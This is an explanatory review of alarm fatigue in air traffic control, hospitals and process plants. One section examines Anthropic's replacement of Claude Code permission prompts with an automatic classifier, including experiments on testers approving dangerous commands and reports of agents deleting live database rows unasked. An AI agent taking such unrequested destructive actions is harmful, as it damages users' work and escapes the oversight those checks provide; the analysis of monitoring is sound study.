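Some professionals who get many false alarms show no sign of a cry-wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five American control facilities. The alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close, and 47% of them were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often.

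Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the same aircraft on radar, so the alert is a backup to their own judgement and they can check it at a glance. This agrees with Manzey's finding that people ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. The result may not hold for people whose only information comes from the alarm. Five facilities are also few for a comparison, and they may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts.

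Counting unanswered alerts can also mislead. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of the alerts were very brief. A lack of response to a brief alert does not necessarily mean that the controller was inattentive.

False alerts can still burden people who go on responding properly. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a centre where expert reviewers classed nearly all of the conflict alerts, 313 of them, as false. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said the alerts made it harder to keep track of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, and the survey did not measure their responses to true alerts.

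### Approving an AI agent's commands

A permission prompt is an alarm that stops the agent until the user answers. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automatic classifier as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

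| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the testers is about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed, so both missed the same commands more often than they would have by chance. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, but would have required a prompt for every action. This small benefit applies to people who approve nearly everything. Someone who saw only a few prompts, for commands that the classifier was unsure about, might do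 much better.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Alarm fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized that command's position. If the position depended on how the session went, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest, and they might have approved the command at any point. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than the overall refusal rate of 13.6%. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so most of the problem existed before fatigue had much time to build up.

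The testers were not working on their own projects either. They were in a practice environment and lost nothing by approving the deletion of a database, which could destroy months of a developer's work in a real project. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, or it might have convinced them that nothing could go wrong. Developers at work could well refuse more than 13.6% of such commands, but the difference would have to be very large for them to refuse 89%.

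The experiment also measured only how often harmful commands were stopped, so a guard that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic's separate measurements on real traffic suggest that the classifier blocks few harmless commands, but they come from different users doing different work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while arguing for a change it had already decided on, so an independent repeat would be useful.

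Figures from real use are consistent with people taking less care when prompts are frequent, but do not prove it. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase, which could come from a change in users or commands as easily as from less care. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some things. But they have far more reasons to reject a plan, such as a poor choice of method, than to reject a routine command.

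Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This is similar to plant operators bypassing a shutdown system after too many spurious trips.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

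This comparison is hard to interpret because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose both modes had 63 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,600 with the classifier. The percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that were harmful.

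Anthropic earlier called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves instead of relying on it.

### Rarity, fatigue and wording

A person may approve a dangerous command for at least three reasons. Danger may be so rare that they no longer expect it. They may be tired of prompts or so used to them that they no longer read them. Or the prompt may not make the danger clear. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and which reasons researchers can tell apart depends on the experiment.

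| Study | What differed between conditions | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss and colleagues | Share of true alarms, and urgency | Distrust of alarms from how urgent they seem |
| Manzey and colleagues | How often danger occurred, with the same detector | Rarity of danger from the quality of the detector |
| Dixon and colleagues | Type of error, and with it the number of alarms | Not distrust from frequent interruption |
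| Cummings and colleagues | Share of true warnings, with 32 warnings each time | Distrust of warnings from their number |
| Anthropic | Number of earlier prompts, perhaps not at random | None of the three reasons |

Manzey's experiments are the best evidence that the rarity of danger alone can lead people to ignore alarms. The detector distinguished danger from normal operation equally well throughout, and the share of true alarms changed only because danger became more or less common.

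Habituation, a weakening response to something seen repeatedly, has a separate effect. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions requested by the apps. Some people saw warnings that always looked the same, and others saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. Attention fell in both groups, but much less in the second. By the end, nearly 80% of people with changing warnings still heeded them, compared with 55% of the others, according to a Fox School of Business article about the study, also titled *Tuning out security warnings*. Rarity cannot explain the gap, because the groups' warnings differed only in appearance.

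Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. This remedy is limited when a system has many guards, because if every alarm sounds urgent, people can't tell which one matters.

All three reasons could have applied in Anthropic's experiment. Each harmless prompt was further evidence that danger was rare, and it may also have tired the testers. To separate these two effects, researchers could place the dangerous command at random after 5, 25 or 50 prompts, and independently vary how many of the earlier prompts deserved a refusal. If fatigue is the cause, refusals should fall as the number of prompts rises, even when many of them are dangerous, whereas if rarity is the cause, refusals should depend mainly on the share of dangerous prompts. To test the wording, researchers could show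 half of the testers a plain description of what each command would do instead of the command itself.

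## Alarm records from hospitals and process plants

Hospital monitors and plant control systems log their alarms automatically, so researchers can count the alarms that staff face at work, where dangers are real and much rarer than in most experiments. The logs seldom show whether an alarm was correct or how staff responded. Researchers have to add that information by checking recordings, filming nurses or observing wards in person.

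### One month in intensive care

In March 2013, a team led by nursing professor Barbara Drew recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The recordings covered all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, according to the UCSF press release *Hospital Logs Staggering 2.5 Million Alarms in Just a Month*.

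| Kind of alarm | What sets it off | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | An abnormal heart rhythm | 1,154,201 |
| Parameter | A vital sign above or below its limit | 612,927 |
| Technical | A loose sensor or a noisy signal | 791,632 |

About 85% of these alarms were silent messages on a screen. The other 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or one every eight minutes. The team did not count the separate alarms on ventilators and drug pumps.

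Four nurse researchers in the study checked 12,671 alarms by hand. These were the alarms of six types that the hospital considered important enough to make a sound. The nurses judged 11,251 of them false (88.8%) and 1,405 true, and could not decide on 15. People often quote the study as showing that 89% of alarms were false, but the nurses checked only 1.1% of the arrhythmia alarms and 0.5% of all alarms.

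| Alarm | What the monitor detects | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about five seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | A fluttering signal without distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats from the lower heart chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more such beats at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 95% |
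| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

Even the press release wrongly applies the 88.8% to all 1,154,201 arrhythmia alarms, although only some of them were checked. About three quarters of the unchecked alarms were messages about extra heartbeats.

The 88.8% figure is the share of alarms that were wrong, not a false-positive rate as the researchers call it. The monitors' precision on these six types was therefore about 11%. Students in the laboratory mostly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which here would mean answering one alarm in nine. Neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate can be calculated from the study, because the nurses examined only moments when an alarm had gone off.

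### A few patients and many alarms

One patient set off 5,725 of the 12,671 checked alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal in the limb electrodes but a clear one in the chest electrode. The monitor recorded seven views of the heart, called leads, but its software did not make full use of them and so missed beats that were plainly visible. The same fault affected other patients. Among the false alarms that the nurses examined for this fault, they could see a heartbeat in at least one lead in 91% of the asystole alarms and 94% of the pause alarms.

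The high share of false alarms does not depend on this one patient. Even if all 5,725 of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

Movement also caused false alarms. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia in six leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The clear lead was often not on the screen, so a nurse looking at the monitor would have seen what looked like an emergency. In one case, the same movement also made the monitor report 162 breaths a minute, so a second guard based on breathing rate would have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

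Setup caused some of the false alarms. The monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients. Worn or loose electrodes mattered less than the team expected, since only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, helped to fund the study, which gives little reason to suspect a bias towards blaming the equipment.

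Another patient had a lasting irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for the rate, more than 200 an hour in total. Most of these alarms were probably correct, but the staff already knew about the condition. A nurse could have raised the limit or turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message.

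Alarm counts are equally uneven at other hospitals. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in Berlin, but a maximum of 9,438, about one every nine seconds. A hospital's average can therefore change a lot when one such patient arrives or leaves.

### Correct alarms that need no action

The international standard for medical alarms defines an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition (quoted in Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*). Non-actionable alarms therefore include all false alarms as well as true alarms that need no treatment.

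The UCSF records contain many true alarms of this kind. Medical guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, so even the 224 true alarms for it were unnecessary. The guidelines recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. One patient had an implanted device that quickly ended each episode. Among the other patients, 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia were for episodes that lasted that long, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

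Two other studies make it possible to sort alarms roughly into false, unneeded and useful ones. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. Reviewers then judged whether each alarm described the child's condition correctly, and whether it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. For *Emergency department monitor alarms rarely change clinical management* (2019), Fleischman, Ciliberto and colleagues had one doctor sit in an emergency department for 53 hours and follow what happened after each of 1,049 alarms.

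| Setting | Alarms | False | True but unneeded | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care | 1,014 | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| General children's ward | 1,431 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Emergency department | 1,049 | 24% | 75% | 0.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the children's figures leave out technical alarms while the emergency department's include many for disconnected sensors. "Useful" in the last row means that the patient's care changed, which happened after 8 of the 1,049 alarms. The observer told staff about any potentially important alarm they had overlooked, so the count should include important alarms that staff would otherwise have missed.

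The eight alarms came from five patients, most of whom had bleeding in the brain or were intoxicated. In four cases staff adjusted a blood pressure drug, and in one they calmed the patient by talking. Every alarm for a stopped heart, ventricular tachycardia or stopped breathing was false.

More accurate readings would help on the children's ward, where most alarms were false, but would do little in the emergency department, where removing every false alarm would raise the share of useful alarms only from 0.8% to about 1%. Fleischman and colleagues suggest wider alarm limits and monitoring fewer patients, but point out that changing the limits would not stop alarms for disconnected sensors, the most common type in their study.

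Reviews usually report one percentage for all non-actionable alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) gives 72% to 99% for older studies and up to 94% for newer reviews. A hospital cannot tell from a high percentage alone whether to replace its sensors or change its alarm limits.

### How long nurses take to respond

Bonafide's team also tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. For each potentially serious alarm that went off while no staff were in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

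| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the raw figures for the ward are less consistent. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest non-actionable alarms. But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the group with the fewest. On the ward, many earlier alarms were therefore associated with some very long delays but not with a general slowdown.

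Alarm fatigue could explain the pattern, but a child with many alarms may also be sicker and keep the nurse busier, or the nurse may have learned that this child's alarms are usually harmless. The study was too small to adjust for workload or illness, and the highest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four said they had responded faster because of it.

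A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses can often tell which alarms matter. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours, and *Study*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. Nurses typically took several minutes to respond, but they answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

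Nurses in that study responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and more slowly when a family member was with the child. Both patterns are consistent with sensible judgement, since a lethal rhythm is urgent and a parent can call for help. The nurses also became a little slower with each hour of the shift, which looks more like tiredness. Those with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they were not yet used to the alarms or did not yet know which ones they could safely leave.

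### Reminders and drug alerts

Electronic patient records produce another kind of alarm. Drug alerts warn about allergies and dangerous combinations of medicines, and reminders suggest care such as vaccinations or cancer screening. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York received between 2010 and mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, and clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

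Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations. If clinicians were overloaded, those who received more alerts, or more repeats, would accept a smaller share of them. If they gradually stopped noticing a familiar alert, acceptance of a new one would start high and then fall.

The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits or patients a clinician handled made no measurable difference. Of six new reminders the team followed over time, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance and then a fall, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

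Much of the estimated 30% drop in the share of reminders accepted may be arithmetic rather than evidence that extra reminders are harmful. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician had time to act on only a fixed number, an increase to 4.2 would reduce the share accepted by 24%, even without fatigue. A 30% drop implies that the number accepted per visit fell by about 8%, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to an 8% rise. The extra reminder therefore seems to have added little or nothing to the number accepted, but it is less clear that it made clinicians neglect the others.

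About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had rejected a drug alert once rejected its repeats 99.9% of the time. This may be alarm fatigue, but a doctor who has already weighed and accepted a risk has good reason to reject the alert again. The study did not check which rejections were medically right.

Timing may matter too. Most of the reminders appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. In interviews published in 2026 as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed such alerts because they had opened the record for another reason.

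### Hospital counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent counts suggest that the problem persists, although several use data that are a few years old. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments during two months of 2023. About 86% were technical alarms, mostly from sensors that had lost their signal. The two larger hospitals had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour.

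Staff at the Swedish hospitals confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour would add about 21 seconds to the median for the less severe alarms, but less than a second for the most severe. Confirming an alarm only requires pressing a button on the monitor, so a quick confirmation does not prove that anyone examined the patient.

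*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from devices that measured blood oxygen and pulse in 49 premature babies in Kenya in 2021 and 2022. The average was about 35 alarms an hour for each baby, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The upper alarm limit for blood oxygen was 96%, which was also the median reading, so about 44% of readings were above it. The protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for babies who were not receiving extra oxygen, but staff did not always do this.

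Newer equipment does not necessarily produce better alarms. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors for hospital wards, describes a system that sent an alert only after a reading had been abnormal for at least 14 minutes. Even so, 878 of its 972 alerts were technical. Of the 94 about a patient's condition, two reviewers judged 33 true and 41 false, and could not decide on the other 20.

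### Alarm limits for process plants

Three documents set targets for the number of alarms that one operator in a process plant should face. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and EEMUA (2024) is the fourth edition. The automation society ISA published its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 followed in 2014. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* describes IEC 62682 as an adaptation of ISA-18.2 and says that all three documents measure performance in similar ways. The table gives typical values from Emerson, a supplier of control systems.

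| Measure for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | 1% to 5% | Over 20% |

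An average of 12 alarms an hour gives the operator five minutes for each. ABB, another supplier, quotes a stricter figure from EEMUA 191 of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or fewer than six an hour. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They are useful rules of thumb, but they do not come from experiments that measured the alarm rate at which operators start to make mistakes.

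By these standards, the larger Swedish emergency departments were at or near the level that calls for action. A UCSF nurse looking after two beds would have been above the target, since two beds had 374 audible alarms a day across all shifts. The comparison is loose because a plant operator may need several minutes to find the cause of an alarm, while a nurse can often deal with one at a glance.

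An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes a flood as starting when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The lower threshold for ending prevents a brief lull from splitting one flood into several.

Published measurements of real plants often fall far outside these limits. Hills (2016), an engineering thesis, compared alarm data from two companies with all three documents and found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the limit. When so many alarms have high priority, operators can no longer use the label to decide which to deal with first. The plant upset that Chemical Processing described had 30 to 70 alarms a minute, which would be 300 to 700 in ten minutes, at least 30 times the flood threshold.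 Two companies and one incident cannot show what is typical, and plants that ask for an alarm review may have worse problems than others.

### One fault, many alarms

Alarms in a plant come in bursts because its parts depend on each other. Suppose a cooling-water pump stops. The first alarm is for the stopped pump, and others soon follow for low flow and low pressure in the pipe. The vessels that the water was cooling then heat up, and each sets off its own temperature alarm. Pressure rises with temperature and some equipment shuts itself down, both of which set off more alarms. A reading that hovers around its limit can also switch the same alarm on and off many times, which engineers call chattering.

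All of these alarms may be correct, so more accurate sensors would not reduce the flood. The operator needs to know that the pump has stopped, but dozens of other messages may soon hide that one. Operators faced a flood of alarms before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales.

A short calculation shows how much these bursts matter. Suppose alarms arrived independently at an average of two every ten minutes, the highest rate that meets Emerson's target. The chance of more than ten in a given ten-minute period would be

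P(more than 10) = e⁻² × (2¹¹/11! + 2¹²/12! + …) ≈ 0.0000083

or about one period in 120,000. An operator's desk would see such a period about once every two years. Yet the target allows up to 1% of periods to have more than ten alarms, which is about 525 periods a year. The target only makes sense if alarms tend to arrive together.

Averages can therefore hide floods. Suppose an operator gets 280 alarms in a day, 200 of them within a single ten-minute period. The daily total is below 288, and only one of the day's 144 ten-minute periods (0.7%) is a flood, so the plant meets both of those targets. But during the flood an alarm arrives every three seconds on average, and only the limit on the most alarms in any ten minutes detects this.

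Correlation between enforcers lowers their combined false alarm rate, but it also makes their alarms tend to arrive together. An operator usually finds twenty alarms harder to handle all at once than spread over a day.

### Neglect or judgement

An unanswered alarm in a log may mean that someone ignored a danger or that they correctly decided to carry on with something more important. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses on a children's ward for about 61 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. The headline suggests neglect because it leaves out these decisions.

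In the emergency department study, staff made no visible response to 64% of alarms. Fleischman and colleagues note that a single observer could not tell whether someone had glanced at a screen and judged the alarm unimportant. To distinguish neglect from judgement, researchers would have to ask staff about each alarm soon afterwards, or have experts decide what a careful person would have done with the same information.

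Staff complaints cannot replace such checks. Some people interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* said that poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on the alerts. A hospital could therefore receive few complaints about alerts that nobody uses.

Software trained to suppress unneeded alarms could learn to suppress some that staff should have answered, if its training labels are based on what staff did. Klopfenstein's team had records of about 13.5 million alarms from intensive care units in Berlin, far too many to check by hand. They wrote rules that label an alarm actionable if the patient's records show a suitable change in breathing support or medication soon afterwards. An alarm that staff wrongly ignored is therefore labelled non-actionable. So is one that staff dealt with by moving the patient, because they often don't record that promptly. The rules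 may also count a change that a doctor had already planned as a response to the alarm.

Researchers can also replay old records to see how many alarms different settings would have prevented. At UCSF, a 30-second delay would have removed all but 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. The remaining 12 were the emergencies, and help would have come 30 seconds later. Researchers cannot tell from the records how that delay would have affected the patients, or whether nurses who heard fewer alarms would have reached them sooner.

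## Trials of ways to reduce alarms

Researchers can judge an alarm programme by whether it reduces alarms, helps staff respond faster or better, and reduces harm. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the others. For example, switching off every monitor would eliminate alarms but endanger patients. Most studies count alarms, and far fewer measure how staff respond or what happens to patients.

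### Changing the oxygen alarm

Blood oxygen readings often dip below the alarm limit for a few seconds and recover without treatment. *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* describes a randomised crossover trial of tight and loose oxygen alarm settings in 21 infants in intensive care. Each infant had both settings, in random order, and the loose settings produced 69% fewer alarms. A machine adjusted each infant's oxygen supply automatically, and most of the infants were fairly stable, so the result may not hold for sicker infants or when nurses adjust the oxygen by hand.

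Mammone (2014), in *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, compared two neuroscience intensive care units at UCSF during March and August 2013. Between the two months, one unit lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounded from 5 to 15 seconds. Its nurses also began to rub patients' skin with fine abrasive paper and apply fresh electrodes every day, for a cleaner heart signal. The other unit carried on as before. Everyone in a unit had the same default settings, so the study is in effect a comparison of two units, although Mammone calls it a randomised trial.

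| Alarms per patient per hour | Unit with changes, before and after | Comparison unit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.81, 0.90 |
| Disconnected electrode | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.40 |
| Poor heart signal (silent) | 11.64, 8.48 | 13.40, 9.41 |
| All heart rhythm alarms | 14.10, 5.42 | 10.33, 12.50 |
| Six critical rhythm alarms | 0.070, 0.083 | 0.070, 0.033 |
| All audible alarms | 6.73, 6.25 | 6.71, 7.07 |

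Oxygen alarms fell by 65% in the unit with the new settings and rose slightly in the other. Alarms for a poor heart signal fell by 27% in the unit that used the electrodes and by 30% in the comparison unit, so the electrodes do not appear to have caused the drop. The share of critical rhythm alarms that were false did not fall with the electrodes. The total number of rhythm alarms fell sharply, but a few patients can produce most of these alarms, and Mammone advises caution about that result.

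Even the large cut in oxygen alarms made little difference to the total number of audible alarms, which fell by 7%, a drop that could be chance. Oxygen alarms had made up only about an eighth of that total. Staff said the unit seemed quieter, but Mammone did not measure noise or how quickly nurses responded.

The trial also roughly tests predictions made from old records. The manufacturer Masimo had predicted, largely from data at ten hospitals, that a limit of 88% with a 15-second delay would remove 85% of oxygen alarms. In Mammone's trial, oxygen alarms fell by 61%. The patients differed, so the prediction may have been right for the wards it came from, but other hospitals may not get the same reduction.

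### Reminders, training and prompts

A few programmes that try to change what nurses do about alarms have measured responses directly. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, studied 115 nurses at a hospital in Istanbul. In one intensive care unit, they placed a laminated card under each monitor reminding nurses to check the alarm settings, and they used three other units as a comparison. After 15 days, average response times in the unit with the cards had fallen from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium-priority alarms and from 13 to 10 for high-priority alarms. Nurses there also reported less alarm fatigue.

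The comparison is less reliable because the researchers observed each unit for only 24 hours before and 24 hours after, and because the nurses knew about the study. In the comparison units, the average response time to medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds in both periods, with the same standard deviation of 24.6. Several other figures for these units are also identical in both periods. Two separate days of observation would be very unlikely to produce so many identical figures, so they may not be independent measurements.

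Training may help too. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports on a four-hour workshop for intensive care nurses in Iran. Observers watched 60 nurses for 100 hours before the workshop and 100 hours after, and the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the units could explain some of the improvement.

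Software can also prompt nurses to adjust an alarm's limit when the alarm becomes a nuisance. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tested one such program, Alarm Advisor, in a 56-bed intensive care unit (*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, 2018). If a nurse had silenced the same alarm five times in half an hour, or the reading had been outside its limit for more than a fifth of that time, a window appeared on the monitor. The nurse could change the limit there or close the window, but the program never changed a limit by itself.

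Ruppel and colleagues compared two months before the installation with two months after. The targeted alarms fell by 4.7%, or about four per bed per day. Blood pressure alarms fell by 16%, breathing alarms by 12% and heart rate alarms by 9%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. The unit had adopted the 88% limit and 15-second delay before the study, which may have left few unnecessary oxygen alarms to remove.

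Nurses reported spending less time on unnecessary alarms, and fewer said they had seen someone ignore an important one. Many of the nurses who answered the second survey had not answered the first. One of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software.

### Switching alarms off

Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, made much larger changes in a 20-bed unit for heart and transplant patients. They switched off ten kinds of alert, including several for extra heartbeats, and changed limits, volumes and delays for others. They gave all 39 nurses extra training. They compared the monitors' logs from the ten weeks before the new settings with those from the ten weeks after.

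The reported 24% reduction is the fall in the raw count of alarms, from 64,500 to 49,319. The unit cared for more patients in the second period, so the rate fell further, from 88 to 59 alarms per patient per day, or 33%. About nine tenths of this fall in the rate came from alarms that the team had switched off. The rate for all other alarms fell only from 58 to 56. Oxygen alarms rose slightly, although the monitors now averaged readings over ten seconds before sounding. This suggests the lower limit in Mammone's trial may have mattered more than the longer delay, but the two units had different patients and monitors.

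Nurses' attitudes did not improve noticeably. Of the 39 nurses, 24 completed surveys both before and after the changes, and almost all still said that nuisance alarms were frequent and disrupted care. Sowan and colleagues had decided to count a change as meaningful only if at least eight nurses changed their answer to a statement, and this did not happen for any statement. The survey could have missed a smaller improvement. The nurses had also moved to a new building with new monitors a few months earlier, and many of their complaints were about how hard the monitors were to use. Each patient still set off 59 alarms a day on average, or about one every 24 minutes.

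Reviews can make the evidence on fatigue look stronger than it is. *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 studies and reports that 12 reduced alarm fatigue. But by its own classification, only five of those 12 measured fatigue directly. The others measured things that may contribute to it, such as the number of alarms. One of the five, the study by Sowan and colleagues, found no meaningful change. The only randomised trial in the review tested training for 93 nurses in China and found a significant reduction in fatigue.

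Sources disagree even about alarm counts. Stirner and colleagues list a 2019 study by Lewis and Oster among three in which total alarms rose, while Topçu and colleagues cite the same study for a 31% fall. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Many programmes combine several changes, but Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found no proof that combined changes work better than single ones.

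### How each method can lose a real alarm

A wider limit removes every alarm for readings between the old limit and the new one, whether or not the patient needs help. If the limit falls from 90% to 88%, a patient whose oxygen settles at 89% no longer sets off an alarm. That may be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another, which is the argument for setting limits for each patient. But individual limits depend on nurses having time to review them. In Mammone's trial, the new default oxygen settings were in place 98% of the time, while nurses carried out the daily electrode routine for only 85% of patients.

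Delaying alarms removes those for problems that end during the delay and postpones the rest. In the Kenyan unit for premature babies, where 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, a 30-second delay would have removed most of them. Staff would have heard the remaining 13% half a minute later. That wait may be acceptable for a slow fall in oxygen but not for a stopped heart.

Hospitals can keep their alarms but sort them into tiers of urgency, some louder than others. Sowan's team lowered the volume of medium-priority alarms and raised that of the most urgent ones. This works only if each alarm is in the right tier, and hospitals disagree about which tier that is. Mammone criticises Boston Medical Center for giving accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest priority, since it needs no treatment. If an alarm is ranked too low, staff may not notice its quiet tone or silent message.

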